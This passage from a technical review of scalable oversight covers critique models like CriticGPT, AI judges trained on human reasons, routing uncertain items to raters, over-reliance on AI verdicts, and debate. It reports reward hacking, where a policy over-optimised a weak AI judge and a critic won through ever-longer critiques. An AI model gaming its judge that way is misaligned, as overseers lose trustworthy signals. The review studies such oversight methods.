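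Another objection in the same critique is that the function opens files only for reading, which is minor at most. For each comment, the rater has to decide whether the problem is real and serious enough to change the rating. Critiques save effort only when checking a comment is easier than finding the fault unaided. If the question is how to solve climate change, a comment about the economics could be as hard to judge as the answer itself.

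### Finding more flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested model-written critiques of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. These raters could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

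Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but raters also found more major ones.

A longer list of complaints could simply contain more mistaken ones. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. The writers then judged the raters' criticisms:

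| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but raters made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The study also found that models could detect flaws that they did not describe. The same model could write critiques and estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues tested both abilities as ways to choose between two summaries. With the first method, they kept the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. With the second, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged how serious each valid criticism was, and they kept the summary with the less serious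 flaw. Choosing by probability gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models.

Some of the missing information might be useless to a rater. For instance, the model could associate a certain writing style with weak summaries without identifying a specific flaw. The result also depended on the task. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, selecting answers by critiques gave better results than selecting them by probabilities.

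### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT at OpenAI from a model in the GPT-4 family, to help the contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT. They trained it with RLHF, as follows:

1. **Inserting a bug.** A contractor takes Python code that ChatGPT wrote, adds a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would. The contractor checks that an existing critique model misses it at least once in three attempts.
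2. **Ranking critiques.** The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They score each from 1 to 7 on several points: whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contains trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
3. **Training a reward model.** The reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
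4. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trains the critique model to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Inserting bugs gives the contractor something close to a gold label. With ordinary code, a contractor may not know whether a critique missed a serious bug or whether an obscure claim in it is true. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when the code had a known bug. Critique models trained without any altered code did much worse in automated tests.

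### Completeness against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT made few false claims, but its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT on natural errors.

McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search. A program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick a passage and criticise it. The model writes four versions, and the reward model keeps the best two. The program then forces another quotation in each of these, and the process repeats. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques, and the program chooses the one with the highest value of

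$$\text{reward model score} + \gamma \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4, before γ is added for each quoted passage. At γ = 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. At γ = 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. A developer can change the balance between completeness and false alarms by adjusting γ, without retraining the model. The main version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

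The right balance depends partly on how many answers contain errors. Suppose a thorough critique model flags 80% of faulty answers and 30% of sound ones, while a cautious one flags 50% and 5%. The table shows how many of their flags are correct:

| Critique model | Half of answers faulty | One answer in ten faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 73% | 23% |
| Cautious | 91% | 53% |

If one answer in ten is faulty, raters using the thorough model would have to reject about three in four of its flags as false alarms. A test with only faulty answers would not reveal these false alarms. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models point out flawed inputs, also includes valid inputs to measure false alarms. It reports that models that detect more errors can also raise more false alarms.

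McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would lead to the best policy, because it was too expensive to collect separate ratings and train a separate policy for every setting.

### Bugs caught by people and by models

The contractors in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each item and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some did not know the relevant software libraries. They expect some people could beat the models, but these contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

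Inserted bugs favour CriticGPT, which trained mostly on bugs of that kind. A second test therefore used natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had already caught and described. Contractors compared critiques of this code without knowing who or what had written them:

| Comparison | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
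| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The standard errors are about two to three percentage points, so all three preferences are clear. But these are preferences between critiques, and style may have influenced them. The test also doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural errors that raters miss, because a person had already caught every error in it.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted person's critique, so it does not measure how accurately people rated the code.

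### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

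The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% comes from a check that did not select answers this way, so the difference does not show that critiques make raters four times as good at finding errors. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, for example, contractors would have downgraded 24% of that quarter, which is also 6% of the total. The gain would then be that contractors had to read only a quarter as many answers. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints. Giving the flagged answers to a second group without the critiques, and having experts settle the disagreements, would show what the critiques added.

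Even so, the result is useful for cleaning data. Answers that CriticGPT flagged were worth checking again, and a flag was more likely to be right when the reward model scored its critique highly.

### What people added to the model's critiques

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mainly filtered what CriticGPT had written.

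People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, though more than people did alone. Their critiques were more complete than those by people alone, but they found no more bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. At a given level of completeness, however, the human-machine teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of its search.

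Another experiment tested whether critiques helped people choose the correct answer. Contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests, without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this is because they had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while an early version of the critique model made only one attempt at each critique. The test still matters because it measured how accurately people compare answers, and reward models learn from such comparisons.

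McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on ratings made with critiques produces a better policy. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that it might not, because a critique model can introduce new biases that are consistent across raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, suggestions from a language model moved people's labels towards the model's own. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to use critique models in its rating process, but its announcement gives no results for a model trained on the assisted ratings.

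### Making inserted errors more realistic

Because of the inserted bugs, the version of CriticGPT without the search also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert errors more like the ones models naturally make.

*SPC* (2025) describes a critique system for reasoning problems. One model changes a correct step into a wrong one, and a second model tries to detect the change. To check that the new step is wrong, a third model completes the solution many times from both the original and the altered step. The altered step counts as wrong only if the success rate drops sharply, for example from 80% to 10%.

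This check confirms that the altered step does damage, but not that a model would make the same mistake on its own. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model asked to insert errors tended to produce overly simple ones, such as misunderstanding a basic property of absolute values. A critique model trained on these may not learn to find the subtler errors that raters need help with. Mixing in natural errors that experts have found seems sensible, even if there are few of them.

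### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Judging a critique directly is difficult, because a critique can give the right verdict for a bad reason. CriticBench, an older benchmark, counted a critique as good if it correctly stated whether a solution was right or wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from this benchmark, and the readers judged 30% of them low quality. Most of these, 26% of all the critiques read, had the right verdict.

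In *RealCritic*, a model criticises a solution and then corrects it, scoring a point if the corrected answer is right. Half of the solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. Across eight sets of mathematics and science questions, GPT-4o scored 55.1% on other models' solutions, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored only 30.5%, because it made many correct solutions wrong. These models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but newer critique models still need to be checked for this error.

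A developer can also use corrections as a training signal. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critique model for code with no human ratings. For each program, it wrote several critiques, and another model revised the program once for each critique. A critique earned a reward R of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training then compared the critiques of the same program:

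$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight critiques lead to passing programs, those two get an A of 1.73 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that program.

The results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, show why both kinds of change matter. All figures are percentages of the whole set of problems:

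| Source of critique | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Model after imitation training | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Imitation training made the reviser repair more programs but also break more working ones, so the total did not improve. Reinforcement learning increased repairs and reduced breakage. With three rounds of critique and revision, the share of solved problems reached 15.15%.

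Most open-ended answers have no tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead rewards a critique when the answer revised in response to it wins preference comparisons. This avoids rating the critiques themselves, but if the preferences favour long answers, the critique model will learn to ask for more detail. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards critiques both for leading to useful revisions and for correctly judging the original solution.

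A critique that helps a model revise an answer may not help a rater judge it. For programs that failed completely, some of the imitation data that Xie and colleagues used advised starting from scratch. That advice may lead to a correct program, but it does not show a rater where the fault is. A rater needs a comment that points to something they can check. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), in which people critique video captions so that a model can revise them, says a good critique should contain no false claims, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. For rating alone, the third requirement matters less than the other two.

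### Training AI judges on people's reasons

Critiques written by people can also improve the AI judges that replace human raters. A judge that only has to pick one of two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding it for correct choices also rewards many choices made for bad reasons.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts explain their preferences. They split each explanation into separate reasons and counted how many the judge model also gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. The judge o3-mini picked the same answer as the expert but praised its emojis and labels, which matched none of the expert's four reasons. The judge o3 matched three of them, after checking the length and noticing a missing product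 name. Overall, the two judges chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched only about half as many reasons as o3. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The models' other reasons were not necessarily wrong, because an expert's list may leave out valid points.

In one experiment, training a judge only on correct choices made its reasons worse. The share of human reasons it matched fell from 25% to 21%, and statements that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of its reasons. Rewarding the judge only for a correct choice with matching reasons raised the matched share to 37%. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when trained on choices alone. In a separate test, a policy trained with a larger judge rewarded this way scored 69% on creative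 writing, compared with 62% for one whose judge had learned from choices alone.

People write explanations for only a small part of most datasets. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained another model to predict how closely a judge's critique would match a person's, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. They call the method RM-NLHF. They report an average accuracy of 64.8% for their 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 61.6% without the reward for good critiques. However, the seven benchmark scores behind the 64.8% figure average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. A policy trained with the judge won 52% of comparisons, against 39% for a policy whose judge had learned from choices alone. Its answers were shorter, so length does not explain the result.

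Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared these methods on the same starting models. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. Their own method learns from the critiques to write a list of key points for each comparison. It then checks how many of these points the judge covers correctly (m), omits (u) or gets wrong (e), and gives a correct choice an extra reward in proportion to

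$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A judge that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong has a q of 6/9, or 0.67. If all of the judge's attempts pick the wrong answer, the method shows it which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and has it try again. The average accuracies on seven benchmarks were:

| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
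|---|---|---|
| Correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching reasons (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The two earlier methods gained almost nothing here over training on correct choices, although the one from Wang, Liu and colleagues could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. *EnGRICH* gained about three points. Policies trained with its judge also scored higher than those trained with the other judges on all three tests of the final model. Part of the gain may come from the much larger language model that turned the human critiques into key points. Repeating the training with critiques written by that model would show how much the human critiques contributed.

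A judge trained this way learns to look for what raters noticed. If a rater overlooks a wrong dose and the judge mentions it, the two earlier methods can reduce the judge's reward, because the comment matches nothing the rater wrote. *EnGRICH* gives no credit for the comment unless its list of key points includes the dose. A developer who wants to reward a judge for finding such errors needs critiques from experts, or answers with inserted errors that the raters know about.

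## Choosing what an assistant shows and which items raters judge

A critique gives raters an AI's opinion of an answer. An assistant can instead show only the evidence it found. Where the AI is reliable, a developer can also accept its judgment without asking a rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both choices at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

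### An AI rater with a confidence score

Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024, to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain, citing the quotes, whether each claim is accurate.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

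The model checked each sentence 50 times, and on average about 33 of these attempts passed an automatic format check. The most common verdict among those that passed became the AI's rating, and the share with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts are "accurate", the AI rates the sentence accurate with a confidence of about 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1.

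Jain and colleagues then used this confidence score for routing, which means choosing between the human and AI answers for each item. They kept the AI's rating if the score was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. On average, 5.5 raters judged each sentence. They were crowd workers with no special skill in checking facts, and they could search the web themselves.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | Other 1,638 |
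|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

(The last column follows from the other two. An appendix to the study gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7%, which is still below the AI's.)

If a share f of items goes to people, and people and the AI are right on shares h and a of those items, then

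$$\text{accuracy with routing} = \text{accuracy of the AI alone} + f\,(h - a)$$

Raters judged the 14.6% of sentences that the AI was uncertain about. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using their judgments there raises overall accuracy from 0.877 to 0.877 + 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.893. The raters' accuracy on the other sentences doesn't affect this result, so people who are less accurate than the AI overall can still improve it. The raters also found the uncertain sentences harder, but their accuracy was 11 points lower than on the other sentences, while the AI's was 32 points lower.

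The gain is about 30 sentences out of 1,918, and this may be a slight overestimate because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on picking exactly 0.62.

### Ten displays compared

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. An assistant can do harm in such cases if raters over-rely on it, accepting wrong advice when they would have done better alone. Raters can also under-rely on it by failing to use correct advice.

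They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a debate made up of one output for the sentence's accuracy and one against it. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without assistance.

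| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
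| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing the quotes, reasoning and verdict together raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on about 110 of the 280 sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains. Showing only the search results and quotes raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong.

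An assistant can reach a wrong verdict from useful evidence, which may be why the quotes did no harm. For example, it might correctly quote how much vitamin C strawberries contain, then compare that amount with the wrong daily requirement. Raters can still make the right comparison from the quote, but they may not try if they also see the verdict.

The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quotes is less certain (p = 0.023), because the study compared each of nine displays against no assistance. If none of the displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one p-value this low.

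An earlier experiment found a similar pattern, which makes the benefit more believable. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims written to fool people. These are their accuracies, split by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
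| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly reduce over-reliance, so a developer probably has to show the evidence without the verdict. Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but checking a claim took 2.5 minutes with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations. Accepting ChatGPT's verdict every time would have been faster than either and correct for 78% of claims.

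### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues showed the search results and quotes again, this time to 264 raters, to collect enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Routing with these votes reached 91.3% on the whole set, compared with 89.3% using unassisted raters.

Some of those two points may come from practice. The unassisted ratings were from the first round of the study, but anyone from the earlier rounds could join the assisted group. A final round gives a fairer comparison, because raters from the same pool, by now more experienced, worked with and without assistance during the same period:

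| What raters saw | Accuracy of routing with majority votes |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotes no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with verdict and confidence, reduced individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Unassisted raters in this round were about as accurate on those sentences as less practised raters had been with quotes.

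Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The more capable raters may also have been more likely to return. A display that helped one group did not help a later group from the same pool, so a developer can't assume that a single test of an assistant will stay valid.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on verdicts.

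Assistance may also slow learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people practised logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, without the AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have asked more often. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy before each session's discussions fell by 6.8 points. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of learning. Neither result concerns evidence shown without a verdict. Still, giving new raters some unassisted work seems sensible, and it also shows whether they still need the assistant.

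### Debate between two AI advocates

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not find an error alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who is assigned an answer to argue for, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

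Results with human judges vary widely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each of two answers, but the arguments didn't help them. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference.

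Debate did better in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could quote from it and a program marked which quotes were genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges also lacked the text, and the advocates were either people or AI models. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives human judges' accuracy, with an arrow from accuracy without help, or before it, to accuracy with help:

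| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advocates | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advocates | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The gain over unaided judges was largest when the advocates had a text that the judge lacked. In that case, a debate can give the judge missing information even if the judge is no better at weighing arguments.

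Relying on a single adviser is risky. In the COVID-19 results, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them. In a debate, the judge also hears the case for the right answer, but each session took about 11 minutes, which would be expensive for routine ratings.

The 16-point rise reported by Carro and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. Their judges chose between two answers, and many started with a false belief, so even random choices after the debate would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%. With roughly 90 judges, the 57.6% accuracy after debate is not clearly better than chance, or than the 48.8% with a single adviser. Judges' confidence was more informative. Across debates in the single-judge and group experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence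 at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in 28% of judgments.

### When debate helps

Tests with AI judges are cheaper, so they cover more tasks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared methods on nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only on tasks where the judge lacked the source text. Even on those tasks, giving the judge the text worked better than debate. Results still differ between newer judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

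*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for conditions that explain such differences. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced most of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

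These conditions may explain why debate failed in the DeepMind fact-checking study. On the uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted raters 67.3%, so the advocates had no advantage in accuracy. Raters could also search the web, so they did not depend on the AI for information. The debate display contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Raters' accuracy barely changed whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the debate. We can infer little from this result about debates between trained advocates on questions that raters cannot research themselves.

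Debate can also make an AI judge harder to exploit while a policy trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge providing the reward. Without a critic, the model over-optimised the reward, which kept rising while accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to write critiques as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. This kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program checked answers.

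In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for complicated objections. Human judges might also favour longer critiques, but the experiment did not include any human judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that advisers cooperate instead of competing when the judge is much weaker than they are. The advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

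### Evidence or verdict

Whether to show raters evidence or a verdict depends on how often the AI is right on the items they see. The next table applies the accuracies from the DeepMind display experiment to sets of items with different AI accuracy. It assumes that raters respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| AI right on | Accept the AI's answer | Rater sees search results and quotes | Rater sees quotes, reasoning and verdict |
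|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 82% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict gives more accurate results than showing only the evidence once the AI is right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's answer without a rater is more accurate than either. If accuracy is the only aim, raters should therefore see the verdict only within this narrow range. Raters would probably do better on easier items than the table assumes, so developers should measure these figures for their own task.

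Raters also have to read the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a question-answering study in which people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues therefore put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants used the evidence less when the AI also explained its verdict, which is another reason to leave the explanation out.

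Showing the AI's confidence has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it made people's reliance on the AI more appropriate, but in the DeepMind study, showing a verdict with a confidence score made people rely on the AI too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, some displays made people follow its advice more often, but none made them better at telling good advice from bad. A developer should therefore measure people's accuracy separately when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as the DeepMind study did.

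### The rater's own judgment before or after advice

Asking raters to answer before they see any advice makes it harder to accept a verdict without thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that this kind of interruption reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also describes research in which the most effective versions tended to frustrate people.

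A first answer is useful even if it doesn't change the final one, because it lets a developer measure reliance directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the rater's first answer and the AI's advice conflict:

| | Rater changes the answer | Rater keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right, AI wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Rater wrong, AI right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |

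If a rater's first answer already matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the rater relied on the AI. The DeepMind study showed raters the assistance from the start, so it did not collect first answers. Its comparison between groups shows the average effect of a display but not which raters followed bad advice.

A reasonable compromise is to show the evidence, record the rater's answer, then reveal the assistant's verdict and let the rater revise the answer. The developer would keep both answers and could use the first if the revisions did more harm than good. This takes longer, so it may make sense only for a sample of items with gold labels.

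### Setting the threshold

The best threshold is the confidence level at which people and the AI are equally accurate. To find it, a developer needs a sample of items with gold labels that both the AI and raters have judged, with the raters using the display they will have in practice. The developer then tries different thresholds on one part of the sample and measures the accuracy of the best one on the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses 40% of its items to choose thresholds. The sample has to be fairly large, because even with 280 uncertain sentences, the 11-point difference between people and the AI has a margin of error of about eight points.

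A high confidence score doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a model on 18 tasks. On one task, labelling empathy, 78% of items had a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 38% of those labels were right, so a threshold of 0.9 would have kept mostly wrong labels.

Raters may also do no better than the AI on items that are hard for the AI. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experienced practitioners to predict the results of 50 experiments comparing two versions of a product. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Sending uncertain items to these experts would add expense and not improve accuracy. If neither people nor the AI can judge an item, leaving it out of the training data is better than recording a guess.

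A developer can save some human work on the uncertain items by counting the AI's rating as one vote. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system in which one person labels each uncertain video. If the label matches the AI's, the system accepts it, and if not, a second person decides. With the accuracies of unassisted raters in the DeepMind study, and assuming that two raters' errors are otherwise independent, this method would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for a single rater, and would take an average of 1.4 human ratings per item. The first person must not see the AI's label, because their agreement would then be weak evidence that the label is right. Adding more AI votes helped less in the video system, since the models usually gave the same label.

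The threshold needs checking again when the AI, the raters or the display changes. In the last round of the DeepMind study, the best threshold for majority votes was 0.70 instead of 0.62.

Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would have seen, and on about 110 of the uncertain ones. If the confident mistakes share a pattern, a policy trained on the labels can learn it, just as it would learn a bias that human raters share. To find such patterns, a developer should also have people check a random sample of the confident items without seeing the AI's verdict.

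## How the benefit of assistance differs between tasks

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending the AI's uncertain items to people produced more accurate labels than using the AI alone. This is an example of complementarity, in which humans and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. Complementarity is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

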